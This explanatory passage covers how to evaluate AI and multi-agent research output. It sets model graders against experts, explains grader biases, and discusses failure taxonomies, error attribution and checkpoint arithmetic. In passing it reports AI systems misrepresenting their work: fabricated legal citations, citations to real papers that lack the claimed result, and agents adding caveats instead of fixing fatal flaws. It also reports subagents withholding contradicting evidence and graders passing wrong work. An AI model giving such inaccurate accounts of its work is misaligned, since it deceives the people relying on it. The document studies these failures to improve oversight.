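The choice of model matters too. Haque and colleagues gave the same grading guidance to three models and eight finance experts, who judged the depth, coherence, assumptions and coverage of research reports on eight companies. When comparing two reports, GPT-5 agreed with the experts 80% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 31%. A team that tested only Sonnet 4 might have concluded that models can't grade investment research. All the graders in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models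 may do better, but a team can't assume so without comparing its own grader with an expert.

### The Polish legal examination

Lawyers who want to join Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, must sit an exam. In the written part, they draft a judgment in an invented case. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models write such judgments, and the official committee marked them by its usual standards. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments against criteria drawn from the committee's documents. The researchers say it also had access to the correct legal analysis.

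| Judgment by | Grader | Legal provisions (of 30) | All substance (of 90) | Language (of 10) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Committee | 0 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | 28 | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Committee | 0 | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 28 | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | Committee | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | GPT-4o | 28 | 77 | 8 | 85 |

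The pass mark is 50, so GPT-4o wrongly passed all three judgments. Its language scores were within a point of the committee's for two of them. For the use of legal provisions, it gave each judgment 28 of 30 points, while the committee gave them all zero. The committee found citations of articles that don't exist and, in the judgment written by GPT-4.1, a legal problem that wasn't in the case. GPT-4o also barely distinguished between the judgments, scoring the one by Bielik, a small Polish model whose text the committee considered nearly incomprehensible, only 5 points below the best.

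Three judgments are a tiny sample, and GPT-4o was already an old model in 2025. The committee also knew it was marking AI output, which may have made it stricter, though its members denied this. These limitations don't easily explain a gap of 28 points out of 30 in the marks for getting the law right. The members admitted that the better texts had looked legitimate to them too until they read closely.

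The criteria were much broader than in the law and finance benchmark. For "Legal provisions", the grader had to decide whether the judgment used existing, necessary and applicable laws, which amounts to redoing the legal analysis. Models did far better on narrow questions. In a separate test on 101 real cases, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on yes-or-no points of procedure, such as whether a representative had filed the appeal.

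### Which grading method works best

Teams can also try to improve a grader by changing how they prompt it. At the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods:

- Single rubric: one call with the experts' scoring guide, unchanged.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the guide in more detail.
- List of items: a separate call for each item on the experts' list, with the results added up.
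- Criteria decomposition: a model splits the guide into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
- Prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy repeatedly adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on artificial examples.

The researchers tried these methods with five models on school essays, answers to biology questions, replies to harmful requests, and records of a single agent trying to order DNA. Not every method suited every task. They measured the average gap between the grader's score and the experts' score as a share of the scale, so 0.10 means the grader is off by a tenth of the scale on average.

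The single rubric did best overall. When GPT-4.1 graded the replies to harmful requests, the rubric's error was 0.098, compared with 0.235 for decomposition, 0.436 for metaprompting and 0.469 for prompt optimisation. On the essays, it did about as well as decomposition and metaprompting. RAND's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, is measured against a weaker model using the same single rubric, so most of that improvement must come from the better model rather than the grading method.

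This doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to split a vague criterion, because in the decomposition method a model did the splitting, and Sharma and colleagues also found that agreement dropped when a model rewrote the criteria. The list of items, which kept the experts' own wording, was less harmful. It cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weakest grader on the biology questions, from 0.263 to 0.155, while the error of GPT-4.1 rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.144. A strong model can apparently handle many criteria in one call, as Anthropic found with Research. Splitting still shows which property failed, even where it doesn't improve the total score. The sensible approach is to have experts write the separate criteria, try them first in a single call, and use separate calls only if those agree better with the experts.

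### Position, length and model family

Dev and colleagues list three biases known from earlier research, though they did not measure them. A grader may favour an output because of its position in the prompt, because it is longer, or because it comes from the same model or model family as the grader.

The order of two outputs can affect which one a grader chooses. A team can measure this effect by grading each pair twice, once in each order. Suppose the verdict changes for 20 of 100 pairs. If the grader chose whichever output came first both times in 17 of those 20 pairs, it is biased towards the first position. If it chose the first position in 10 pairs and the second in the other 10, the changes look like ordinary variation between runs. Either way, the team should treat those 20 pairs as ties.

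The evidence on length is more direct. Sharma and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 to 0.28 between a report's length and its score for the products from Google and OpenAI. Length would then account for only about 6% to 8% of the variation in scores. Even this may not be bias, since a longer report has room to satisfy more criteria. Separating the two explanations requires varying the length while keeping the information the same, which a team can easily do by padding a few of its reports with repetition and grading them again. Zhou and colleagues instruct their grader not to reward length.

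In the Polish examination, GPT-4o gave its highest mark to the longest text, Claude's. Karp and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o overvalued verbosity, but it also gave 85 to Bielik's text, which the committee criticised as far too short.

The evidence on whether graders favour models from their own family is indirect. GPT-4o ranked Claude's judgment above that of GPT-4.1, which is also from OpenAI. In the study of investment research, GPT-5 graded the reports of four AI products and put OpenAI's joint last. Both results would be unlikely if the graders strongly preferred their own family, though a mild preference could still have raised OpenAI's marks. The law and finance benchmark doesn't settle the question, because its grader, o4-mini, and its top-ranked models are all from OpenAI. Akyürek and colleagues pooled the answers of GPT-5 and Claude when they measured agreement, so their kappa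 doesn't show whether o4-mini was more lenient towards GPT-5.

### When the grader shares the agents' errors

A grader can miss errors even when it is unbiased. If it runs on the same model as the agents, it has the same training and much the same gaps in its knowledge, so it is likely to accept false claims that seemed plausible enough for the agents to include in the report.

A grader can miss many more errors when it shares the false beliefs that caused them. Suppose that 20 of 100 reports contain a factual error, and that a grader catches 70% of errors, whatever their origin. It misses 6. Now suppose that 10 of the 20 errors come from false beliefs that the grader shares, and the other 10 are careless mistakes, which it still catches 70% of the time. It misses all 10 of the shared errors and 3 of the careless ones, so its false accepts more than double, from 6 to 13.

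In a multi-agent system, the lead agent, subagents and grader may all run on the same model. If they do, their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of agents suggests. The same is true of agreement between closely related models. Zhou and colleagues repeated their grading with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found 86.6% agreement with Claude Opus 4.5. They take this as evidence that their results don't depend on one model's biases, but both models come from Anthropic, so the test can't rule out a bias they share.

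Using a grader from another company should help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. In the Polish examination, models from three developers each produced a judgment, and all three named the wrong adjudicating panel and scored zero for legal provisions. The models had worked from the same retrieved documents, which may have misled them all. Subagents that rely on the same poor source could also make the same mistakes. It is safer to give the grader evidence that doesn't depend on any model's memory, such as the cited page, a test result or a reference answer. GPT-4o's marks show that even a reference answer doesn't help if the grader fails to apply it.

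### What high average agreement can hide

One question in the Polish researchers' test on points of procedure was whether the appeal had arrived in time, and only 4% of the appeals were late. A grader that answered "in time" for every case would be right 96% of the time and miss every late appeal. Kappa for that question would be 0, but if the team pooled it with 20 easier questions, the average could still look excellent.

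Pooled figures for real graders have the same weakness. The kappa of 0.60 in law and finance covers everything from following instructions to legal accuracy, so agreement could be high on instructions and much lower on accuracy. Kappa also gives a disagreement over a trivial criterion the same weight as one over whether the advice would lose the client's case.

Weighted scores can hide a serious fault even when the grader finds it. Sharma and colleagues reserve the weights −4 and −5 for errors that make a response harmful or invalidate its reasoning. Suppose a report meets all its positive criteria, worth 40 points in total, but contains one fault worth −5. It scores 35/40, or 0.88, and would pass a release threshold of 0.80. The Polish committee avoids this by disqualifying any judgment with a cardinal error, whatever its total. A team can do the same by making its most serious criteria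 separate pass-or-fail conditions.

The grader still has to detect the fault, and a general agreement study may show very little about whether it does. If a serious fault occurs in 1% of reports, a random sample of 100 contains one example on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. To test this, a team has to collect known cases or plant the fault in good reports.

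## What expert graders add and how far they agree

A model grader works from its prompt, its training and whatever its tools can find. An expert should also know which results are already published, what the author of a loosely worded question meant, and whether anyone in the field would care about the answer. Models are still weak at recognising what is already published. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI research tools up to June 2026, concludes that even leading language models fail to judge novelty reliably. But experts are slow, and they disagree with one another more than calling their judgement a "gold standard" suggests.

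### Aletheia and 700 open problems

Google DeepMind's *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) contains an unusually detailed record of expert grading. The researchers ran a system called Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a small multi-agent system that includes a model grader. A Generator writes a solution in ordinary mathematical language, a Verifier looks for faults, and a Reviser repairs them. They repeat this until the Verifier approves a solution or they reach a preset limit on attempts. The team found that a model notices flaws it overlooked while writing if it checks the finished solution without seeing its earlier reasoning. This may be because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong solution look better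 supported than it is.

The Verifier approved answers to 212 of the 700 problems. A first round of human review cut these to 27 candidates, which specialists in the relevant fields then examined. The final grades for all 212 were:

| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 |
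| Ambiguous | 12 |

Excluding the ambiguous cases, 68.5% of the answers that the Verifier approved on the open problems were mathematically wrong. Aletheia had done far better on a set of PhD-level exercises, where it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems and more than 82% of those solutions were right. The two tests used somewhat different versions of the underlying model, but the difference in questions probably matters more, since an exercise has settled wording and a known answer. A team that had tested the Verifier only on the exercises would have greatly underestimated how often it approved wrong answers to the open problems.

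Reviewers graded only what the Verifier had approved, so the counts don't show how many good solutions it rejected.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

A solution is technically correct if it proves the statement as written. But the written statement of an old problem may omit a condition that specialists take for granted, and without that condition the problem can become easy or trivial. This is why 50 of the 63 technically correct answers did not solve the problem Erdős intended.

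Problem 75 shows how hard this can be to spot. It concerns infinite networks of points that need uncountably many colours if no two connected points may share a colour. Another of Google's internal models proved a stronger version, which the website also listed. Outside experts then told the team that the listed problem was not the one Erdős intended. The website had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but he had misstated it there. The correct version of the stronger problem also restricts the size of the network, and the model's construction is too large.

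Finding this required someone to know that Erdős had stated the problem correctly in two other papers. Comparing the proof with the statement, or the statement with its source, would not have revealed it.

### Whether a result is new and whether it matters

Eight of the 13 problems that Aletheia addressed already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia itself cited the existing work for five of them. For the other three, it wrote its own proof, and an earlier solution turned up later. Problem 397, for example, is nearly identical to a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

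The remaining five solutions appeared to be new, but sources differ on the number. Feng and colleagues counted five in their revision of 5 February 2026, after reclassifying problem 935 as a rediscovery. The companion paper, finished a few days later, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) both give four. An earlier solution can always be found after a claim of novelty is made. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), about a different AI system's proof, rightly claims only that no earlier solution had been found at the time of writing.

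Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without citing it. The proof of the stronger version of problem 75 raised this suspicion because it followed essentially the same argument as a 1982 paper that the model had not cited. The team searched the logs but couldn't tell whether the model had rediscovered the argument or remembered it, since logs can show which pages an agent opened but not what the model learned in training.

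The companion paper proposes a scale for how much a result matters, from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (landmark breakthrough). The team put three of its four new solutions at level 0 and the fourth, to problem 1051, at level 1. Most of the solutions were quite elementary, and the problems seem to have stayed open because few people had looked at them. A perfect check of correctness would have passed 63 answers, but the team considered only one of them more than negligibly new.

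### Two papers that the experts rejected

Open-ended research is harder to grade than an Erdős problem because it has no set statement to prove. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were still unpublished, so the agents could not look up the findings. The researchers asked the papers' original authors to grade the results as they would a conference submission.

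For each question, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and separate credit for computing. It could delegate work to subagents, so this was a test of a multi-agent system. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them. The other asked for a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to help with only one technical fault. The authors rejected both papers:

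| | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (of 6) | 2 | 1 |

Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected mainly to the reasoning in the second paper. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. It offered another method, but that method's score fell from 0.76 on artificial data to 0.60 on real data, where 0.5 is chance. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute called the experiments in the first paper "bizarre" and thought the results came from choices made after the fact. Both found the writing nearly impenetrable, but they were impressed by the literature reviews and recognised some of their own early ideas in the agents' first hypotheses.

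The agents had access to AI reviewers during the work, and these raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer did not accept a draft in any of about fifteen rounds. But it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The human experts were much clearer about which flaws were fatal. They were also harsher than the AI reviewer, which mostly returned a "weak reject". Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

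Both papers also ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which a program check could have caught in a moment.

Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. They had also spent months on their own answers and may have favoured those, although Feng and colleagues describe three mathematicians who preferred an AI solution to their own and replaced the proofs in their paper with it. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same weaknesses, so the result doesn't seem limited to one model.

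### How often experts agree

The best-known test of expert agreement comes from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that sent the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the variation in review scores was subjective, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 between two reviewers' scores for the same paper. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

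Those last two figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. A committee that rejected everything would then have agreed with the other one on 75% of papers, exactly as often as the real committees agreed. Their kappa is much lower:

kappa = (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.33

Software maintainers may be no more consistent, given that METR's reviewers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged.

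In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) compared experts with a model grader. They used an automated pipeline to turn research ideas into short reports with experiments. They recruited 50 people online, screening for a graduate degree and for either verified expertise in computer science or a specialisation in AI. Each person compared one pair of reports without knowing which method had produced the ideas. There were only 10 pairs, with five people judging each.

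Two participants agreed with each other 58% of the time, while GPT-5.5 agreed with individual participants 68% of the time and matched the majority on 8 of the 10 pairs. The higher figure does not necessarily make the model the better judge, because a grader that usually sides with the majority can agree with individuals more often than they agree with each other. If five participants split four to one on every pair, any two of them would agree 60% of the time on average. A grader that sided with the majority on eight pairs and the minority on two would agree with individuals 68% of the time, because (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.68.

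The 95% interval around the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so the true figure could be below 58%. The participants were qualified in the general field but weren't specialists in each report's topic. Two of the researchers co-founded the company that funded the work and sells research tools. The result probably applies to reports from multi-agent systems too, since readers see only the finished text, but it is too small to justify replacing experts with a model.

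### Unreliable experts or an unclear criterion

Low agreement can have several causes, which call for different remedies. Experts may apply different standards, as those who looked for made-up values in transcripts apparently did. They may be careless or have too little time. The outputs may also be so close in quality that the choice between them is nearly arbitrary, which could explain much of the disagreement over the 10 pairs of reports.

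A team can separate some of these causes by giving experts a few of the same outputs again several weeks later, in a different order. Suppose experts agree with their own earlier verdicts 95% of the time but with each other only 65% of the time. Each expert is consistent, so they probably read the criterion differently. The team should ask for their reasons and rewrite the criterion to clarify the point on which they differ. If the experts also agree with their own earlier verdicts only 65% of the time, clearer wording may help less. Either the outputs are borderline or the experts need more time and evidence.

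The evidence so far suggests that how far experts agree depends a great deal on the question they are asked. The three experts who compared software evaluations on five named criteria agreed almost perfectly. Broader questions such as "Which report is better?" and "Should this conference accept the paper?" each combine several judgements, and two careful people can weigh originality against rigour differently without either making a mistake.

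Where such differences are legitimate, averaging helps. If two individual reviewers correlate at 0.5, the average scores of two separate panels of k reviewers correlate at:

0.5k / (1 + 0.5(k − 1))

This gives 0.67 for panels of two and 0.80 for panels of four. Averaging can't remove an error that all the reviewers share, such as a misreading of what Erdős meant.

### A protocol for expert grading

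A sound procedure keeps the experts independent at first and brings them together only where they differ:

1. Remove anything that reveals which system produced an output, and hide any verdict from a model grader. Randomise the order. Where comparable human work exists, mix some in, as METR did.
2. Have two experts grade each output separately, one criterion at a time. They mark it pass, fail or unsure, and point to the passage that decided the matter.
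3. Calculate agreement for each criterion before anyone discusses the cases.
4. Send disagreements and unsure verdicts to a third expert, who reads both sets of reasons and makes the final decision.

Separate criteria matter because a correct output can still fail in other ways. Jiang and colleagues mention a mathematics test called First Proof that grades correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A single grade of "correct" would have grouped Aletheia's 50 answers to unintended questions with the 13 that answered the intended questions.

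The unsure option keeps graders from recording guesses as verdicts. Forcing them to call the 12 ambiguous answers from Aletheia right or wrong would have distorted the results. The team should report the share of unsure verdicts next to the agreement figure, because an expert who marks every difficult case as unsure will look very reliable on the rest.

A majority vote could replace the third expert. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that in another test of Aletheia, a majority of assessors accepted six of its solutions. Voting is reasonable for judging significance, where experts can legitimately disagree, but it is riskier for correctness, because four of five experts can miss a real gap in a proof that the fifth finds. The third expert should therefore check the alleged fault directly rather than just count opinions.

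### What expert grading costs

The agents wrote each of their two papers in six days. Kirgis and colleagues report that grading a paper in this depth takes an expert days, which is one reason they studied only two. A conference reviewer may spend only a few hours on a paper. NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine the core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line, and this quicker kind of review leaves more errors undiscovered.

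AI systems can write papers much faster than experts can review them. Kong and colleagues cite one system that produces a paper for about $15, and another, FARS, that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours, or nine and a half days. If we assume, for illustration, that an expert needs two working days per paper, reviewing those 100 papers would take 200 working days.

Double grading takes more expert time. If 100 reports need half an hour each, one expert could grade them in 50 hours, and two would need 100 hours between them. If the two disagree or are unsure about 20 reports, and a third expert spends 45 minutes on each, the total rises to 115 hours. A team without that much expert time could have the second expert grade a random 20 of the reports. This would add 10 hours to the first expert's 50 and still give a rough measure of agreement.

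Expert grading can be limited by a shortage of qualified people as well as by money. Feng and colleagues point out that only a few people are equipped to judge the novelty and significance of most results in research mathematics. Aletheia's two rounds of human review were a sensible response, since specialists had to examine 27 candidates instead of 212. Artiles and colleagues needed thousands of comparisons and used model graders for nearly all of them.

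### When people accept wrong output

Expert review helps only if the expert is ready to reject what the system produced. Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output that one would have rejected with more care or without a machine's endorsement. The Polish examiners came close to this when they at first found the better judgments convincing. People on social media briefly took Problem 333 for the first Erdős problem that AI had solved on its own, but the answer followed from a theorem that Erdős had published with D. J. Newman in 1977, before he posed the question.

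Better systems can make overreliance more likely, because their mistakes are harder to spot. Without internet access, the model behind Aletheia sometimes cited papers that don't exist, which a quick search exposes. After training with search tools, it more often cited real papers for results that they don't contain. In one example, it attributed a "classical result" to a real 1976 paper by Galambos that doesn't contain it. An expert who checks only that the paper exists will miss the error.

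A favourable verdict from another grader can have a similar effect. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues gave too much weight to their most lenient AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts, although the other reviewers were far less positive. This evidence comes from agents, but a human expert who sees a "pass" before opening a report could easily read it less critically too.

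A team can measure in its own reviews whether seeing the model grader's verdict makes experts miss errors. In an invented example, the grader has passed 40 reports that each contain one known error, and experts see its verdict on a random half of them. They catch 14 of the 20 errors without the verdict and 9 of the 20 with it, so seeing the verdict appears to make them miss five more errors, a quarter of the 20. A real difference of that size could be due to chance, so the team would need more reports to confirm it.

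The obvious remedy is to have experts record their own verdict before they see the grader's. Asking them to quote the sentence in the source that supports a claim would also have exposed the Galambos citation, because no such sentence exists. Planting a few errors in each batch would show whether experts still catch them, though experts would spend some time reviewing reports whose faults the team already knows.

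## Errors that arise between agents

A grader that sees only the final output can miss an error made several handoffs earlier, because later agents have built on the wrong result, made the rest of the output consistent with it and perhaps approved it.

### How errors spread

In an invented example, a lead agent asks a subagent for the size of Germany's heat-pump market, and the subagent returns the figure for the whole of Europe. Three other subagents use this figure to calculate a company's market share, the growth rate and the likely sales of a new factory. All four figures in the finished report are consistent with one another. A grader that compares cited figures with their sources can catch the wrong market size, but the other three figures have no source because the agents calculated them, and their arithmetic is correct.

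*Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage one error can do. The researchers gave a multi-agent system 150 maths problems and 150 programming problems, and planted an error in the intermediate result of one randomly chosen agent. Accuracy fell from 96.7% to 46.7% in maths and from 86.0% to 39.3% in programming. Later agents corrected or worked around the error in only about half of the cases. The researchers chose errors that mattered to the task, so an ordinary slip would probably do less harm.

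Such a run needn't crash or look unusual. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that wrong runs often finish without any hard error signal.

Two agents can also each do correct work that gives a wrong result when combined. Suppose one agent writes a function that returns a parcel's weight in kilograms, and another writes pricing code that expects pounds. Both pass their own unit tests, but customers pay for less than half the parcel's weight. A test that runs the two pieces together would expose the fault. For this reason, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking every component can't replace checking the whole system.

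An agent whose job is to check the others helps only if it examines the evidence for itself. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that estimated a probability. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found anything substantial, yet the chain still returned a confident answer. In another case, agents criticised each other's estimates, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

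Agreement among agents can therefore be very weak evidence that they are right. If three agents each get a fact wrong 10% of the time, independently, all three are wrong in 0.1% of cases. If they all copy the fact from the same web page, and such pages are wrong 10% of the time, that figure rises to 10%. Sharing a model has a similar but usually weaker effect, as it does for graders. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that detect agent failures, warns that even agreement between models from different companies can reflect shared preferences.

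### Fourteen failure modes

Much of the later work on these faults uses a taxonomy from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). To build it, experts read 150 traces closely and derived the categories from what they saw. Annotators labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. A language model then applied the finished taxonomy to a dataset of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. It has 14 failure modes in three groups:

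| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | disobeying the task specification; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
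| Verification | stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Some errors between agents are nearly invisible in the final output. A subagent might find a study that contradicts the report's conclusion but leave it out of its summary. The lead agent then never sees the study, and every citation in the report is still accurate, so the omission shows up only in the trace.

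Kappa among the human annotators was 0.88, higher than most of the expert agreement figures so far. But these annotators had just worked out the definitions together, and a new team applying them would probably agree less at first.

The automatic annotator matched the human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. If the model and the humans reported failures equally often, these figures imply that a given failure mode was present about 15% of the time, so an annotator that always answered "absent" would have been right about 85% of the time. On the same assumption, the automatic annotator missed roughly a fifth of the failures. It is accurate enough to compare how common the modes are, but not to establish that an individual run is free of failures.

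The most common failure modes aren't necessarily the most harmful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the taxonomy to newer models and compares failed traces with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, 71% of failed traces contained repeated steps, but so did 59% of successful ones. The difference was much larger for incorrect verification, which appeared in 66% of failed traces and 14% of successful ones. With Kimi K2, the figures for incorrect verification were 83% and 43%. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a run that ends in a wrong answer can't have had a final check that worked. Still, it suggests that a team reading traces should start with what the checking agent looked at.

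The taxonomy also assumes that the agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep private records. These agents can't lose a shared conversation history because they don't have one, but an agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs. None of the taxonomy's 14 failures corresponds to this one.

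### Finding the agent and the step responsible

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for the decisive error in a failed run, which is the earliest step where a correct action would have led to success. Three experts in AI agents labelled this step in 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. They did not rerun the systems to check whether a correct action would have changed the outcome, so the labels are informed opinions.

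Labelling took the three experts 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run. They sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had browsed to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and the three discussed these until they all agreed.

The researchers then tested whether a model could do the same work. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. The abstract attributes both figures to "the best method", but they come from different methods. GPT-4o named the agent most accurately when it read the whole trace at once, and the step most accurately when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake.

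Methods have since improved a great deal. The most accurate on this dataset appears to be EMFA, from Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. It works out which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then follows these links backwards from the visible failure, and forwards again to mark where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where it was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a model judges which of them, if repaired, would have made the run succeed.

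The table compares accuracy when the grader doesn't know the correct answer to the task, as is usually the case with new outputs. The hand-built system is Magentic-One, whose traces have up to 130 steps. Software assembled the other teams, and their traces have at most 10 steps.

| Method | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step | Generated: agent | Generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
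| Whole trace at once, 2025 | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| One step at a time, 2025 | 32.8% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
| EMFA, 2026 | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

EMFA still picks the wrong step in half of the short runs and two-thirds of the long ones. On the 58 hand-built runs, it beats the previous best method by only 3.45 percentage points, or two runs.

Zhao and colleagues scored other methods on the generated runs, and the best method found the decisive step in 45.2% of them. *ASCon* (2026), a model trained for this task, found the step 63.9% of the time, but on a different set of runs, so the two figures aren't comparable. EMFA, which runs on GPT-4o, did worse when Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with any of three newer open-weight models, possibly because EMFA's prompts suit GPT-4o.

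Some causes may be impossible to find in the trace. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) points out that many companies hide their models' reasoning, so an error may begin in the hidden reasoning and become visible only several steps later. In *MAESTRO*, several model graders given the same final responses and correct answers attributed the failures to different causes.

These methods are more useful for a batch of failures than for a single one. On the hand-built system, the experts and all three 2025 methods attributed the most decisive errors to the web-browsing agent, so a developer could reasonably work on that agent first. To help find the exact step in one run, *StepFinder* (2026) provides a ranked list of candidates, which a person can check in less time than it takes to read the whole trace.

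All of this begins after someone discovers that the run failed. To catch an error before other agents use it, a team has to check intermediate results while the system is running.

### The arithmetic of a checkpoint

At a checkpoint, a grader examines an intermediate result before the system continues. In the system that Wang and colleagues built, a small, cheap decision model called Jev screens the result. The work continues unless Jev flags the result, in which case a larger language model reviews it and either accepts it or sends it back with comments. An expert could review the flagged results instead.

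Three numbers determine how well this works:

- p, the share of intermediate results that are wrong
- r, the detection rate, or the share of wrong results that the screen flags
- f, the false alarm rate, or the share of good results that it flags

The escalated share is pr + (1 − p)f, and the share of all results that are wrong but not escalated is p(1 − r).

With invented values of p = 0.2, r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, 200 of 1,000 intermediate results are wrong. The screen flags 180 of these and misses 20. It also flags 80 of the 800 good results. The reviewer receives 260 results, or 26%, and nearly a third of them are false alarms. The other 740 continue without review, and 20 of them are wrong, which is 2% of all results and 2.7% of those released.

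The chance of a missed error grows over a run. With five such independent checkpoints, the chance that no error gets through is 0.98 to the power of five, or 90.4%, so 9.6% of runs contain at least one missed error. This assumes that the reviewer fixes every wrong result it receives and that no later agent corrects a missed one. Without any checkpoints, 67% of runs would contain an error. The checkpoints require an average of 1.3 reviews per run, which would take an expert 13 minutes at ten minutes each.

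Jev did slightly better than this example in tests. It detected 95.3% of the planted errors in maths and 91.3% in programming, with false alarm rates of 4.0% and 6.7%. With Jev and the larger reviewer in place, the system's accuracy recovered from 46.7% to 94.0% in maths and from 39.3% to 84.7% in programming.

A small general-purpose model, Qwen3-1.7B, had even fewer false alarms, with none in maths and 0.7% in programming. But it caught only 61.3% of the planted errors in maths and 44.7% in programming, so a team that compared the screens by false alarms alone would have chosen the worse one.

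Planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones, which matters because the result is sensitive to the detection rate r. If r were 0.6 instead of 0.9 in the example, 8% of results would be missed errors, and 34% of five-checkpoint runs would contain at least one. The error rate p has to come from ordinary traces, as Wang and colleagues stress, because researchers choose the share of errors in a planted test. Someone with the relevant knowledge has to grade a sample of real intermediate results to estimate all three numbers.

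### When graders miss the same errors

Adding a second grader at each checkpoint can reduce missed errors. Suppose both graders have r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, their mistakes are independent, and a flag from either one triggers a review. Then only 1% of wrong results get past both. Missed errors fall from 2% of all results to 0.2%, and only 1.0% of five-checkpoint runs contain one. The share of results escalated rises from 26% to 35%, mostly because the second grader adds false alarms.

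Now suppose the graders run on the same model, and 5% of the wrong results rest on a false belief that neither can detect. Each grader must catch about 94.7% of the other errors to keep its overall detection rate at 90%. Both graders then miss the same 5.3% of the wrong results, instead of 1%. Missed errors make up 1.05% of all results, and 5.2% of runs contain at least one, about five times as many as with independent graders. The number of reviews stays almost the same, so the team spends nearly as much on the second grader but gets much less protection.

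Shared blind spots also matter when several graders check for the same error. If five independent graders each had a 90% chance of catching the wrong market figure, it would get past all five once in 100,000 times, but it would get past them every time if they shared a blind spot that made them accept it.

The 9.6% figure assumes that misses are independent. When the five checkpoints examine different results but share a blind spot, misses can cluster, so that fewer runs are affected but each contains more missed errors. In the extreme case, 2% of runs are affected and all five of their intermediate results are wrong. A team should therefore count missed errors per run as well as the share of runs affected.

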